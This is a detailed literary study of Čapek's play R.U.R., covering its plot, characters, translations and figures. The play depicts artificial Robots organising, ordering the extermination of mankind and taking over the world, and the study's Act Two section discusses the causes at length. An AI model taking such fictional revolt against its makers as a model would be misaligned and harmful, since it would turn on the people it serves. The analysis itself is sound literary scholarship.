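# Karel Čapek's R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots): plot, characters and ending

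## The factory island, its people and how the Robots are made

*R.U.R.* is a Czech science-fiction play about a company, Rossum's Universal Robots, that makes artificial workers out of living matter and sells them all over the world. Jiří Holý's *Karel Čapek* (2018) dates the play's completion to April 1920. It came out as a book that November, and the National Theatre in Prague staged it in January 1921.

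Its author, Karel Čapek (1890–1938), was a novelist, playwright, critic and journalist who often wrote with his brother, the painter Josef Čapek. He spoke out against both fascism and communism. He never won the Nobel Prize in Literature, though he was nominated seven times, according to *Karel Čapek* (2022) in the online literary journal Blackbird.

The play has a comic prologue and three acts, with a ten-year gap after the prologue. English quotations below come mostly from David Wyllie's unabridged translation, Čapek (2010), *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, and the figures come from the Czech text, Čapek (2004), *R.U.R*. Most early English readers knew a shortened version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, Capek (1923), *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, in which the prologue becomes Act One and the last act becomes an epilogue.

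The word "robot" comes from this play, though Čapek credited his brother Josef with it. Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) prints Čapek's account in English, from a newspaper piece of 24 December 1933. He had run to Josef with the idea for the play and complained that he did not know what to call the artificial workers. He had thought of *Laboři*, but it seemed too literal. Josef, who was painting with a brush in his mouth, muttered that he should call them *Roboti*. The Czech noun *robota* means forced labour of the kind serfs performed, and the MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* traces it to a Slavic root meaning "slave". A synopsis printed with the Selver-Playfair version explains "Robot" as the Czech for "worker", which leaves out the sense of compulsion.

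### Domin's office

The prologue opens shortly before noon in the factory's central office on a remote island. Posters on the wall advertise "The Cheapest Workforce You Can Get", and the bookcase holds wine and spirits. Harry Domin, the central director, a tall man of about thirty-eight, is dictating letters to his typist, Sulla. In one letter he refuses a customer compensation for Robots damaged at sea, because the company had warned the captain that his ship was unfit to carry them. In the next he confirms an order from Hamburg for fifteen thousand Robots.

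A Robot named Marius shows in Helena Glory, the elegant twenty-one-year-old daughter of a President Glory. Čapek doesn't specify what he is president of, and Wyllie makes him a managing director. Domin finishes Helena's sentences for her, usually wrongly. When she lifts her veil, he forgets what he was saying, guesses at her age, and offers her the history of the invention. He knows it by heart and, partway through reciting it, says a full stop aloud.

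### The two Rossums

Domin recites that a young scientist named Rossum came to the island in 1920 to study marine animals. The online Czech text calls him a great "philosopher", but the edition *RUR* (Čapek, 1994) has "physiologist", which fits his work far better. Rossum tried to synthesise protoplasm, the living substance of cells, and in 1932 he found a material that behaved exactly like living matter although its chemistry was different. He wrote in his notes that nature had found only one way to organise living matter, and that he had found another that was simpler, quicker and easier to mould.

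That second chemistry of life is the only scientific marvel in the play. Rossum still had to get the life out of the test tube, speed up its growth, make it form organs, and find suitable enzymes and hormones. Domin cheerfully admits that he understands none of this. He says the old man could have used the substance to make a worm fifty metres long or a *medúza* with the brain of Socrates. Both English versions print "Medusa", but the Czech word is lowercase and means jellyfish, which is more likely because Rossum was a marine biologist.

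According to Domin, old Rossum had no sense of humour, so he set out to copy a normal vertebrate. He spent years on an artificial dog, which turned out something like a stunted calf and died within days. He then spent ten years making a man with everything a real man has, including the appendix, tonsils, navel and sexual glands, but the result lived for only three days. Rossum was a fierce materialist who wanted to use science to depose God, and he meant to prove that nobody had ever needed a creator by making a man in a laboratory, identical to a real one down to the last hair.

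Old Rossum's nephew, an engineer, arrived and thought it absurd to spend ten years making a man. They quarrelled until young Rossum locked his uncle in a laboratory with his failures and started production himself. The old man cursed him, botched two more monsters, and died there. Domin dismisses the schoolbooks' story of a partnership between two great men as paid advertising. But Domin is himself a salesman trying to impress a visitor, and no one else in the prologue gives an account of what happened.

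Young Rossum simplified human anatomy by removing whatever did not serve work directly. In Domin's phrase, "he threw out the man and put in the robot". A man feels joy, plays the violin and likes to go for a walk, but none of that helps him to weave or add up figures. Domin tells Helena that the best worker is the cheapest, not the honest and devoted one she supposes, and that the cheapest is the one with the fewest needs. Young Rossum also made four-metre Super-Robots, but their limbs snapped for no apparent reason. He too is dead by the time of the prologue.

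The surname Rossum plays on the Czech *rozum*, "reason". Čapek explained it for a London paper as "Mr. Intellectual" or "Mr. Brain". In his explanation of the two Rossums, quoted in the MIT Press Reader, the uncle stands for nineteenth-century scientific materialism, while the nephew has no metaphysical worries and "is not concerned to prove, but to manufacture."

### Sulla and the dissecting room

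Domin calls back the typist, Sulla, and invites Helena to feel her skin. Helena has taken Sulla for a woman and refuses to believe she is a Robot. Sulla has down on her cheek, recommends a safer ship for the voyage home, and can write a letter's greeting in four languages. Helena decides that the company has forced a girl to pose as a Robot for publicity and calls Domin a liar.

Domin answers by ordering Marius to take Sulla to the dissecting room and have her cut open, so that Helena can come down afterwards and look. "You don't kill a machine," he says. Helena throws her arms around Sulla, who is willing to go. Sulla knows that she would "cease to move" and expresses no other opinion about it. Domin asks Marius whether he would pity her. In Czech, Marius replies with a single word, *Neznám*, roughly "not known to me". Domin concludes that Robots do not fear death because they have no pleasures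 to hold them to life.

Helena can only say that it is vile and ask why a female Robot is called Sulla, the name of a Roman general. Domin had thought that Marius and Sulla were lovers, but they were enemies in a civil war.

### From dough to Robot

Domin points out bricklayers and clerks through the window, all of them Robots. Sirens sound at noon because Robots do not know when to stop working. Domin describes the tour he has planned for the afternoon.

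Production begins at the kneading machines, each of which mixes dough for a thousand Robots at a time. Livers and brains are made in vats, bones in a separate factory, and nerves, veins and kilometres of digestive tubing in a spinning mill. The parts are put together as on a car assembly line, where each worker adds one piece and the body moves automatically to the next. The fresh products then go to a drying room and a store, where they "work". Helena takes this to mean labour and is horrified that they must start so soon. Domin means that they settle, as new furniture does. The Robots get used to existing while their insides knit together and a good deal grows in them that nobody put there. The factory has to leave "a little space for natural development".

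Next, the Robots learn to speak, write and count. They could repeat a twenty-volume encyclopedia word for word, but they never think of anything new. Domin remarks that they would do well as university teachers. The company then sorts and ships them. A steady percentage are defective and go to the *stoupa*, a stamping mill that crushes them. Wyllie translates *stoupa* more mildly as "scrap heap".

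A Robot is therefore made of flesh, although it was never an embryo or a child. Holý reports that Čapek objected in 1935 that his Robots were not mechanisms made of sheet metal and cogwheels, and that he had been thinking of biochemistry. Domin calls them "living machines" and stresses whichever word suits him. He treats them as machines when Helena asks about killing one, and as living things when he explains why they need time to grow together. The Selver-Playfair version cuts the assembly line, the drying room and the schooling, so its readers lost most of the evidence on this point.

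### The directors and the League of Humanity

Five more men come in, and Helena, who has just mistaken a Robot for a woman, takes them all for Robots. She asks whether the way people treat them ever pains them. She calls them brothers and tells them that the League of Humanity, with over 200,000 members, stands behind them. They are baffled at first and then delighted. One says that they live like Indians out here and that it is good to know old Europe has not forgotten them. They ask whether the League will send a theatre or an orchestra. Domin then explains that the staff are Robots but the management is human. Holý places the prologue close to grotesque comedy or a parody of a love story, and describes Helena as a type, the romantic *ingénue*.

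The men are all high-spirited but differ in outlook. Fabry, an engineer and the general technical director, believes that anything faster is progress and that childhood is, technically speaking, a waste of time. Busman, the commercial director, thinks in terms of prices. Dr. Hallemeier, huge, loud and red-haired, runs the institute for the psychology and education of Robots and speaks most bluntly about what they are. Dr. Gall heads physiology and research and later alters some of the Robots in secret. Alquist, who is in charge of construction, is older than the rest, careless in his dress, and the only one with doubts.

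Helena confesses that she came to stir up the Robots, but nobody minds. (In Wyllie's translation she wants to "destroy your business", which is vaguer than the Czech.) Every ship brings missionaries, anarchists or the Salvation Army, and the company lets them preach in the warehouse because the Robots remember every word and do nothing about it. Fabry asks her to enrol the whole management in the League, saying that machines deserve proper treatment.

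### What a Robot lacks

The League wants Robots to have wages, and Hallemeier asks what they would buy. Robots have no sense of taste and will eat pineapple or straw. No one has seen a Robot smile. They have no will, passions, history or soul, and they do not even love themselves. Domin later adds that male and female Robots feel no attraction. The company makes female models only because customers are used to women as maids, shop assistants and typists.

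The Robots cannot breed. Helena's old nurse, Nana, who first appears in Act One, says this most plainly when she remarks that even a dog has young but the Robots have none. She is devout and loathes them as heathens and an insult to the Creator.

Helena asks Hallemeier whether the Robots have no love and no *vzdor*, which means defiance, though Wyllie translates it as "courage". The difference matters because Hallemeier answers that Robots now and then have something like an epileptic fit. A Robot flings down whatever it is holding, stands still and grinds its teeth, and then has to go to the stamping mill. The managers call this Robot cramp. Hallemeier attributes it to a disorder of the organism, and Domin to a fault in production. "No, no, that's their soul!" says Helena, and Fabry asks whether a soul begins with the grinding of teeth. In the Selver-Playfair version she also suggests "a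 sort of revolt", which has no equivalent in the Czech text. The prologue leaves the cause open, but the fits come up in answer to her question about defiance, and the company destroys every Robot that has one without finding out why.

Gall is working on nerves for pain, not studying the cramp. Young Rossum simplified the nervous system too much, and Robots now push their hands into machines or smash their own heads because they feel no pain. Pain would act as an automatic guard against damage. Asked whether it will make the Robots happier, Gall says, "Quite the opposite, but it will be a technical improvement." The aim is to save money, but pain would also give a Robot its first reason to protect its own body, and Domin's proof in the dissecting room depended on Robots having no such reason.

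### The arithmetic of cheap labour

The translations disagree on some of the numbers that the directors throw at Helena.

| Figure in the prologue | Czech | Wyllie | Selver-Playfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots made per day | 15,000 | 15,000 | cut |
| Life of the better Robots | perhaps 20 years | up to 20 years | about 20 years |
| Price with clothes | $120 | $120 | $150 |
| Price fifteen years earlier | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
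| Cost per hour with food | ¾ cent | ¾ cent | ¾ cent |
| Workers each one replaces | 2½ | 2½ | 2½ |
| Robots in the warehouse | 347,000 | 347,000 | 347,000 |
| Members of the League | over 200,000 | over 2,000 | over 200,000 |

Wyllie's figure of 2,000 looks like a mistake, and it doesn't fit Busman's remark that this is quite a respectable number. The $150 may come from the office poster, where a new tropical model costs "150 d."

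At 15,000 a day, the factory makes about 5.5 million Robots a year. If each lasted twenty years, their number would level off at roughly 110 million, doing the work of about 270 million people. These figures are upper limits, because Domin says only that the better grades will "perhaps" last twenty years, and output was almost certainly lower when a Robot cost $10,000. Even so, the Hamburg order he is dictating when the play opens equals one day's production.

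The price of a Robot has fallen by almost 99 per cent in fifteen years, to $120. Spread over twenty years of ten-hour days, that comes to about a sixth of a cent an hour, so most of the three-quarters of a cent Busman quotes must be upkeep. No human wage can compete with this, and Busman says factories must buy Robots or go under. He laughs when Helena points out that these factories put their workers out of work. The company has also put half a million tropical Robots on the Argentine pampas to grow wheat, and a pound of bread in Europe now costs two cents, though Helena doesn't know what she pays for it.

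### Paradise, and five minutes to decide

Alquist says that every worker in the world will lose his job, and Domin agrees. Domin argues that within ten years Robots will produce so much that goods will have no price and everyone will take what he needs. With no work left to do, people will do only what they love and live to perfect themselves. He grants that "terrible things" may happen first and says that nobody can prevent them. Nobody asks how people without wages will eat in the meantime, and he does not explain it.

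Alquist objects that the future Domin describes sounds too much like Paradise. He says there used to be something good in serving, something great in humility, and some kind of virtue in work and weariness. Domin half concedes the point ("Maybe there was") but says that whoever remakes the world cannot reckon with what gets lost. God condemned Adam to eat his bread in the sweat of his face, and Domin promises that the company will lift that sentence and make man lord of creation. They disagree about whether work is only a burden. Domin gives no argument that it is, and only describes life without it. Helena says she would like to believe him.

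The directors invite Helena to a meal and rush off to cook it themselves, since Robots have no palate. Domin puts his watch on the table. He has five minutes, and with three left he asks her to marry him. If she refuses, he says, she will have to take one of the other five, because they have all fallen in love with her and will ask in turn. She tells him to marry a Robot, and he replies that a Robot is not a woman. In the last minute he puts his hands on her shoulders. She calls him a brute and a madman and begs him to let go because he is crushing her. According to the stage direction, she is still resisting when she says "Not for anything in the world ... but Harry!" The Selver-Playfair version turns this into ordinary courtship, with a note that she does not mean her protest and a kiss that she returns.

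The others come back in aprons, with flowers and a napkin. Domin asks whether they have finished baking, using a Czech verb that can also mean cooking up a deal. Busman says they have, and Domin answers, "So have we."

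## How the revolt comes about and humanity is killed

Act One begins ten years to the day after Helena Glory arrived on the island. She is now married to Domin. The directors creep into her drawing room with flowers before she is up, and their presents include a pearl necklace from Busman and a new cyclamen that Hallemeier has bred in her honour. When Helena reaches into Domin's pocket for the next gift, she pulls out a revolver. His own present, waiting in the harbour, is what he calls a good solid boat, but she can see that it is a gunboat. It is named *Ultimus*, "the last". No ship, letter or telegram has reached the island for a week, and Domin tells her that this means a holiday.

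### Massacres, and a week without a birth

Helena reminds Domin of what has gone wrong since they met. Workers rose against the Robots and smashed them. People then gave the Robots weapons, and the Robots killed a great many people. Governments later turned Robots into soldiers, and wars became more frequent. In the Czech, people arm the Robots against the workers' risings. Wyllie's translation obscures this by saying that the Robots "were given weapons to defend themselves". Domin answers that the directors foresaw all this and that it is only a transition.

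Nana finds a week-old newspaper and reads it out syllable by syllable. It reports that Robot soldiers in the Balkans have massacred over 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders. Helena seizes on the mention of orders, because it means that people told the Robots to do it. Robots in Le Havre have founded their first organisation, which Nana decides can't be important. The paper also reports another week without a single recorded birth. In the Selver-Playfair version, Nana also reads of a rebellion in Madrid, where Robot infantry have fired on a crowd and killed or wounded nine thousand people.

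Nobody in the play knows why the births have stopped, though three people offer Helena a reason. Nana says God is punishing people for trying to create as he does, and is now driving them out of the world as he once drove them out of Paradise. Alquist, who has spent years laying bricks because it calms him, says the world has become "Domin's Sodom", a paradise where nobody needs to work, suffer or even reach for food any more, and that women will not bear children to men who are superfluous. Gall first admits that he doesn't know, then says that there is a surplus of labour, that man is a relic, and that it is as if making Robots had offended nature.

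Gall, a physiologist, gives no physiological explanation for why births have stopped. He substitutes nature for Nana's God. Alquist's account could explain a falling birth rate, but hardly a rate of zero. All three agree that the Robots are somehow the cause, and Helena, who has no children herself, accepts that much. The Selver-Playfair version replaces Alquist's speech about Paradise with new lines for Gall, in which universities petition for fewer Robots, the company's shareholders refuse, and governments demand more for their armies.

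### Radius and the needle

That morning a Robot named Radius smashes statues and pictures, grinds his teeth and foams at the mouth. The household thinks he has Robot cramp, for which he would be destroyed in the stamping mill. But Radius is one of the Altered Robots. Gall gave him what Helena calls the biggest brain in the world, and Helena put him in the library so that he could read everything and show everyone that Robots are equal to people.

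Helena has Radius brought in and asks why he hates her. He says people are less capable than Robots and only give orders. He will not work for her and wants no master. She offers him a post in charge of other Robots, and he replies, "I wish to be the master of people." He tells her she can send him to the stamping mill. Instead, she writes a note asking Domin to spare him.

Gall turns Radius to the window, covers and uncovers his eyes to watch the pupils, and jabs his hand with a needle. The pupils react, the hand jerks away, and the sensitivity is raised. Gall concludes that this was not a Robot cramp and suggests defiance, rage or revolt. Defiance (*vzdor*) is the word Helena used in the prologue when she asked what Robots lacked. She asks whether Radius has a soul. Gall doesn't know, but says there is something ugly about him. When she asks whether hatred makes the Altered Robots more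 like people, he shrugs and says that it too is progress.

Radius's reaction to the needle shows that he feels pain, but his indifference to the stamping mill suggests that he doesn't fear death. In the Selver-Playfair version, however, Gall listens to Radius's heart and hears it flutter when he says Radius will go to the mill, then settle when he takes the threat back. Gall decides that "the rascal" may no longer be a Robot at all.

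### The fire

Helena asks Gall what would happen if somebody suddenly stopped the production of Robots. He says it would be a terrible blow to people, because they would have to go back to where they were, unless it is already too late. He adds that mankind would stone anyone who proposed it, since it is more comfortable to let Robots do the work. Helena then asks about Hallemeier's flowers and learns that they are sterile. The Czech phrase for such a flower is *hluchý květ*, literally "deaf blossom", and Alquist has just used it to describe the human race.

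Helena tells Nana to light a fire, although it is the middle of summer. She paces the room, pulls some petals off the flowers and makes up her mind. Then she carries in both copies of Rossum's manuscript, an armful of yellowed papers, and burns them sheet by sheet. She asks Nana what she would say if this were the greatest invention in the world, and Nana says to burn it.

Helena wants children to be born again and everyone to leave the island. She doesn't know about the revolt because the men have kept it from her. Minutes later they walk in wearing frock coats and medals, singing that it is all over, and Domin finally explains. The organisation at Le Havre had issued an appeal to all the Robots of the world. Then the ships, normally twenty a day, stopped coming, and the directors halted production and waited. Domin had ordered the ship *Ultimus* six months earlier, when there were already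 "some signs". The men planned to sail away with the manuscript, leave the factory idle for a month and then dictate terms. Helena turns pale and asks why nobody told her, though Domin has already said that such matters are not for her.

### The mail boat

The men are celebrating because the mail boat *Amelia* is coming in on time, at half past eleven. Hallemeier, who is drinking, says that if the timetable holds, then human laws, God's laws and the laws of the universe hold too. He considers the timetable worth more than Homer or all of Kant.

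Helena begs them to close the factory, but Domin says they are about to open one in every country. Each will make "National Robots" with their own colour, hair and language. The Robots will not understand one another, and people will bring them up a little, as he puts it, so that every Robot hates the Robots of other factories to the grave. Hallemeier looks forward to black, Swedish, Italian and Chinese Robots, and would like to see someone preach brotherhood to them. Domin wants mankind to have a hundred more years to reach what it is capable of, whatever it takes. In the Czech he wants to keep mankind *u vesla*, "at the oar", an idiom for being in charge. In Wyllie's translation he wants mankind "with his nose to the grindstone", which is nearly the opposite of what Domin has worked for.

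Wyllie calls the Robots' organisation at Le Havre a "union", but the Czech phrase is *rasová organizace*, a "racial organisation". The Robots have united as a race against humankind, and Domin plans to break up that unity by dividing them into nations.

Fabry comes back from the harbour with a leaflet. The *Amelia* has brought bales of them and no other post. The ship arrived on time because Robots sent it. In the leaflet, the organisation declares man an enemy and an outlaw in the universe. It calls him a parasite on Robots, who it says are stronger and more intelligent. It orders all Robots to exterminate mankind, sparing neither men nor women. They are to preserve the factories, railways, machines, mines and raw materials, destroy everything else, and then go back to work, because work must not stop. They are to begin killing as soon as they receive the order.

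Domin wonders who taught the Robots such phrases. No one says so, but the company may well be responsible, since it used to let visiting anarchists preach to them in the warehouse.

Busman runs in to say that Robots already hold the *Ultimus* and have surrounded the house. The factory sirens sound. Helena thinks they mark noon, as they did on the day she arrived, but Domin sees from his watch that it is too early, and the sirens are the Robots' signal to attack.

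### The siege, and who is to blame

Act Two takes place in the same room, with Helena playing the piano next door. Robots stand silently along the garden fence. Looking out at a hundred thousand identical faces, Gall says it was a mistake to make them so alike. Fabry cuts the flex of a desk lamp with nail scissors and wires up the fence, which can now carry 1,200 volts (200 in Wyllie's translation). A small bulb on the mantelpiece shows whether the men at the power station are still holding out. Busman has brought the company's ledgers and adds them up aloud through everything that follows.

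The guns of the *Ultimus* swing towards the house. Gall says old Europe committed a crime by teaching Robots to fight. Alquist says the crime was making them. Domin regrets nothing. He wanted to end the slavery of work and turn all mankind into an aristocracy. Alquist replies that neither the two Rossums nor the shareholders ever had this dream, and that mankind will die of the shareholders' dividends. Domin says the devil can take the dividends, because he did it for himself. He may well be sincere, but that doesn't answer Alquist, who is talking about what kept the factory running.

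Robots touch the fence, and the current kills five. Alquist asks again who is to blame, and accuses science, technology, Domin, himself and everyone else of killing mankind for their own grandiosity, somebody's profits and progress. Then Gall says that he is responsible. Three years earlier he secretly began to change the Robots' bodies, above all their "irritability", a physiologist's term for how readily living tissue responds to a stimulus. He says that they stopped being machines, and that they now know they are stronger than people and hate everything human.

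Helena comes in and says that Gall changed the Robots because she asked him to. She had wanted him to give them souls, and he had told her that he could change only the "physiological correlate", the bodily side of whatever a soul is. She pitied the Robots but also feared they would come to hate people, and she thought they could not hate so much if they were a little more human. Domin answers that nobody hates man as much as man does. In the Czech he adds that if you turned stones into people, they would stone us. Gall insists that the experiment was his own. Helena says she knew he couldn't refuse her, and Domin says this is because Gall loves her, as they all do.

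Busman offers to act as Helena's advocate. Gall changed only a few hundred Robots, one for every million of the old sort, so Busman argues that the change has no practical importance. He blames the revolt on the number of Robots. Once they were stronger than mankind, he says, it was bound to happen, and the directors hurried it along. But he adds that the directors weren't really in control, because demand governs production. Everyone wanted Robots, and every shabby little order added a pebble to the avalanche while the management chattered about progress. The Selver-Playfair version cuts this speech, the fullest economic argument in the play, to a few lines.

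His estimate of one in a million favors the person he is defending and may be too low. If a few hundred Robots are one in a million, the world must hold hundreds of millions. At the prologue's rate of 15,000 a day, the factory would have made only about 55 million in the ten years since. Either output has risen several times over, or the true proportion is nearer one in two hundred thousand. In both cases, there are far too few Altered Robots to have killed everyone themselves.

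The Robots' numbers, which Busman blames for the revolt, explain why they win but not why they want to fight. At the time of the prologue, six men were already living among hundreds of thousands of Robots, and no Robot had organised against them. The unabridged text also contains evidence against Busman's explanation, which nobody in the room mentions. In Act One, Gall tells Helena that Damon, the best of the Robots he altered, went to Le Havre. In Wyllie's translation a firm there bought him, while in the Czech the company sold him "to Le Havre". The first Robot organisation appears in Le Havre. On the island, Radius, whom Gall also altered, gives the orders.

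Čapek never states that Damon founded the organisation, but he names Le Havre several times in one act, and in Act Three Damon arrives from there and speaks as the Robots' government. It is hard to explain the sale any other way. A few hundred rebels would be enough if the other Robots obeyed them. In the Czech, the leaflet reads *nařizujeme vám*, "we order you", and ordinary Robots had been obeying orders for years, including orders to massacre civilians. The Selver-Playfair version omits Damon and the sale, so its readers had much less reason to doubt Busman.

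Gall still claims too much when he says that his change explains everything. Robot cramp existed before he altered anyone. Robot Helena, whom he modelled on Helena Glory and kept on the island, wanders about in a daze and shows no hatred. The Altered Robots also would have had no army to command without both the orders Busman describes and the states Gall himself blames. Most likely, Gall's experiment made Robots want to revolt after trade and war had already given them the means.

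Humanity is already dying out when the Robots revolt, because children are no longer being born. Even if Gall had left the Robots alone and they had gone on obeying, the last people would have died of old age within about a century unless births resumed.

### What the manuscript was worth

Busman proposes giving the Robots the factory and Rossum's manuscript in exchange for letting the people on the island sail away. The Robots have intelligence, power and weapons, but without the manuscript they cannot make new Robots, and in twenty years they will all be dead. Domin sees that whoever holds the secret will be master of the world, and that if they sell it, mankind will never be rid of the Robots. He weighs this against the lives of the thirty-odd people on the island. Fabry, Gall and Hallemeier vote to sell, and Alquist leaves it to the will of God. Busman is amazed that anyone would hand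 over the whole manuscript, but Domin refuses to cheat. In the Selver-Playfair version, Busman also suggests shelling the factory from the *Ultimus* once they are safely aboard.

Helena asks whether Domin wants her opinion. He says it is too great a responsibility for her and goes to the safe. While he is away, Fabry imagines a little state with one ship, from which mankind will win back the world. Domin returns hoarse, asking who has stolen the manuscript, and Helena confesses that she burned it. He rakes through the ashes and finds one scrap, with a few words about adding "biogen" to something. Gall and Hallemeier know almost all the rest by heart, but they don't know how to make the biogen and a substance called enzyme Omega, and without these nothing in the vats will live. Gall made both himself, rarely and in tiny amounts, and always with the manuscript in front of him. Working them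 out again could take years.

The fire leaves the people in the room with nothing to bargain with, so they cannot get out, and leaves the Robots, who cannot breed, with no way to replace themselves. Fabry sees this almost at once and tells Helena that she did right. Gall adds that the Robots will die out and the world will belong to people again, even if only a few savages are left on some tiny island.

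That is partly kindness, but it is also partly right. Busman's bargain would have saved only the people on Rossum's island, since the leaflet had already ordered the death of everyone else, and in return the Robots would have gained the power to multiply for ever. Domin had suggested destroying the manuscript, but the others preferred to sell it. Helena, whom nobody consulted, had already destroyed it. Her act does not save humanity, because the few savages Gall spoke of turn out not to exist.

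### The fence and the lamp

Busman has worked out that the company has 520 million in banknotes and cheques, and he is sure that half a billion can buy anything. He stumbles out with bundles of money. From the window, the others recognise the leader of the Robots as Radius. Fabry takes aim, but Helena, who has already saved Radius once that day, begs him not to shoot, and he lowers his revolver.

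Busman runs to the electrified fence, holds up the money and points at the house. The others shout at him to keep away from the railings, but he touches them and dies before anyone can switch off the current. His offer was hopeless anyway, because Robots don't want to buy anything, as Hallemeier had explained ten years earlier. Gall looks at the body with half a billion on its chest and compares the money to dry leaves on a dead squirrel.

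Fabry lights the bulb on the mantelpiece again, and it still works. The humans take turns addressing it, calling it a spark of the human mind, a holy candle and the first fire at the mouth of a cave. Helena sees it as the family lamp in the evening and speaks as if telling children that it is time to sleep. The bulb then goes out because the Robots have taken the power station, which also cuts the power to the fence.

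The men divide up the house. Gall takes the gate, Fabry the stairs and Alquist the hall, though Alquist refuses a gun and says he is going there to die. Domin follows Helena into the next room. Hallemeier drags furniture against the door, telling himself that a man must never give in, and a Robot climbs through the window behind him and stabs him. Domin had a vision earlier in the act of how each of them would die, and in it Hallemeier was stabbed. Čapek shows only this death on stage. The men at the window reported Busman's, and the other deaths happen out of sight, amid gunfire and explosions. Robots come in from each side, and when Radius asks whether they have finished, they say they have.

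Two Robots drag in Alquist. Radius first says to kill him, then looks at him and changes his mind. When another Robot objects that Alquist is a human being, Radius replies, in Wyllie's translation, "He is a worker". In the Czech he says *Je to Robot*, "He is a Robot", because Alquist works with his hands as Robots do. Alquist asks to die, but Radius tells him that he will toil (*robit*, a verb from the same root as "robot") and build houses for the new Robots. Radius doesn't yet know that the factory he has captured cannot make new Robots.

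Radius climbs onto the barricade and proclaims the rule of the Robots over land, sea and stars. Alquist asks what they have done and warns, "We shall perish without people." He includes himself in the Czech, but Wyllie's translation has "You'll all die". Radius answers that there are no people, and orders the Robots back to work.

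## The last human, and the love of Primus and Robot Helena

Act Three is set at night in one of the factory's laboratories, with a dissecting room next door. Alquist, the builder whom the Robots spared, is trying to rediscover how to make them. He is not a scientist, and he has the directors' books but not Rossum's manuscript, which Helena burned. Less than two years have passed since the revolt, because Gall, who died in it, made two of the Robots who appear in this act two years earlier.

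Nothing in the test tubes comes to life, and Alquist smashes one. He asks what the stars are for when there are no people. He goes to the mirror over the wash basin because he hasn't seen a human face for so long, and sees yellow, chattering teeth and an old man's tears. In the Czech, he regrets that the scientists didn't write everything down, and asks Gall and the others why they carried so much away in their heads. Wyllie's translation reverses the regret, so that Alquist wishes they had "never written it down".

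According to the synopsis printed with the Selver-Playfair version, the Robots "saved the wrong man" and should have kept the company's physicist. They would have done better with Gall, though he had said he was no old Rossum.

### The committee

A servant announces the Central Committee of Robots. Alquist has repeatedly told the Robots to look for people, and the servant reports that they have sent ships and expeditions everywhere without finding anyone. Five Robots come in, including Radius and Damon. Damon has arrived from Le Havre and speaks as the Robots' government.

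The Robots have multiplied their work and have nowhere left to put what they make. When Alquist asks whom it is for, one of them says the next generation. But there is no next generation, because the machines produce only bloody lumps of meat. The skin won't stick to the flesh, or the flesh to the bones. One Robot begs Alquist for mercy. In the Czech he says that horror is falling on them and that they will put right everything they have done. Wyllie translates the promise as "We repair everything as well as we can", which sounds more like maintenance than remorse.

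Another Robot says they have orders to kill Alquist if he keeps silent, and he tells them to go ahead. Damon then invites him to name any price for the secret of making Robots, which nobody has anymore. Busman had earlier wanted to trade it to the Robots for some thirty lives.

The unabridged text gives no count of Robot deaths. In the Selver-Playfair version, a Robot reports that eight million have died this year and that none will be left within twenty years. If deaths continue at that rate, about 160 million Robots are still alive, though this estimate is rough. The total would be higher if the factory had been expanding before the revolt, because most Robots would be young and deaths would rise later. If fighting killed many of the eight million, the total would be lower. Eight million deaths a year is about 22,000 a day, roughly one and a half times the daily output Domin boasted of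 in the prologue.

Alquist asks the Robots why they destroyed mankind. One says they wanted to become people. Radius says they wanted to live and were more capable. Another says that people gave them weapons, so they had to become the masters. Damon tells Alquist to read history, because anyone who wants to be like people must kill and rule. Alquist replies that nothing is more foreign to man than his own image. In the leaflet that launched the massacre, the Robots had called man a parasite and had not mentioned wanting to resemble him. They may have changed their minds since, or they may be flattering Alquist because he is the one man who can help them, though Damon's answer is hardly flattering.

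Alquist tells the Robots that if they want to live, they should breed like animals. A Robot answers that people did not give them the means. In the Selver-Playfair version, the reply is "You made us sterile." Damon plans instead to build *tisíc parních matek*, "a thousand steam mothers", and pour out a river of life from them. Wyllie's translation changes the mothers to "steam machines", which loses the grotesque image.

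When Alquist says that Robots are machines, one replies that they once were, but horror and pain have turned them into souls. Others describe thoughts that enter them from outside, and a voice inside them that laments and speaks of eternity. They take it for the voice of people, whom they now call their fathers, and they ask for their inheritance. Alquist says there isn't one. He tells them that he never loved Robots, but that one of his eyes weeps for people and the other for them.

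### Damon on the table

Damon tells Alquist to experiment on living Robots. Alquist protests that he has never killed, that his hands shake too much to hold a scalpel, and that tears would keep him from seeing what he was doing. Damon keeps repeating "living bodies" until Alquist snaps and orders him into the dissecting room. Damon backs away and asks why it must be him, but then agrees to go.

In the prologue, Sulla was ready to go when Domin ordered her to the dissecting room to prove that she was a Robot, but Damon hesitates when he faces dissection. His life now matters to him, whether because of what Gall did to him or what he has been through since.

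The cutting happens offstage. Alquist shows Damon the knife and asks whether he still wants this, and Damon tells him to begin. Between screams, Damon shouts at Alquist to cut faster. Alquist rushes out and throws off his bloody white coat. Radius calls from the doorway that Damon is still alive and the work should go on. When Alquist refuses, Radius remarks that Robots can endure more than he can.

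Damon then staggers in, wrapped in a bloody sheet, and stammers that he is alive and that it is better to live. Two Robots lead him away, and Čapek doesn't reveal whether he survives. Alquist has learned nothing from cutting him. He washes his hands over and over in water that a young female Robot pours for him. She says her name is Helena and that Mrs. Domin gave it to her. Alquist refuses to call her by it and sends her out. Then he turns off the lamps, lies down on a couch and pulls a black coat over himself.

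### Sunrise

Robot Helena slips back in and calls Primus, a male Robot. She plays with the test tubes, looks into the microscope and knocks over one of Alquist's experiments. They quarrel about whose fault it was. Then she notices Alquist's notes and calls Primus to look. He tells her that this is the secret of life and, reading on, calls it the greatest thing in the world. She wants him to leave the nasty secret alone and come to the window, because the sun is rising and the birds are singing.

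In Czech, Robot Helena draws out the word for "awful", *hrrozné*, with a doubled *r*, just as Helena Glory does when she explains why she burned the manuscript. Gall copied Helena Glory's face for this Robot, and Čapek also gives the Robot her way of speaking.

Robot Helena says her body and heart ache and she thinks she must die. Primus has talked to her in his sleep, in some foreign or new language. He couldn't understand a word, yet he knows he has never said anything more beautiful. She has found a house with an overgrown garden where people used to live. Two dogs there have puppies and lick her hands. When she holds the puppies in her lap, she stops thinking or worrying about anything until sunset, and afterwards she feels she has done far more than a lot of work.

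Everyone has told Robot Helena that she is useless for work, and by the company's standards she is the least successful product in the play. According to the prologue, young Rossum removed whatever did not help a worker to work, including the wish to go for a walk. When she looks out of the window, Robot Helena shows that she has regained what he removed.

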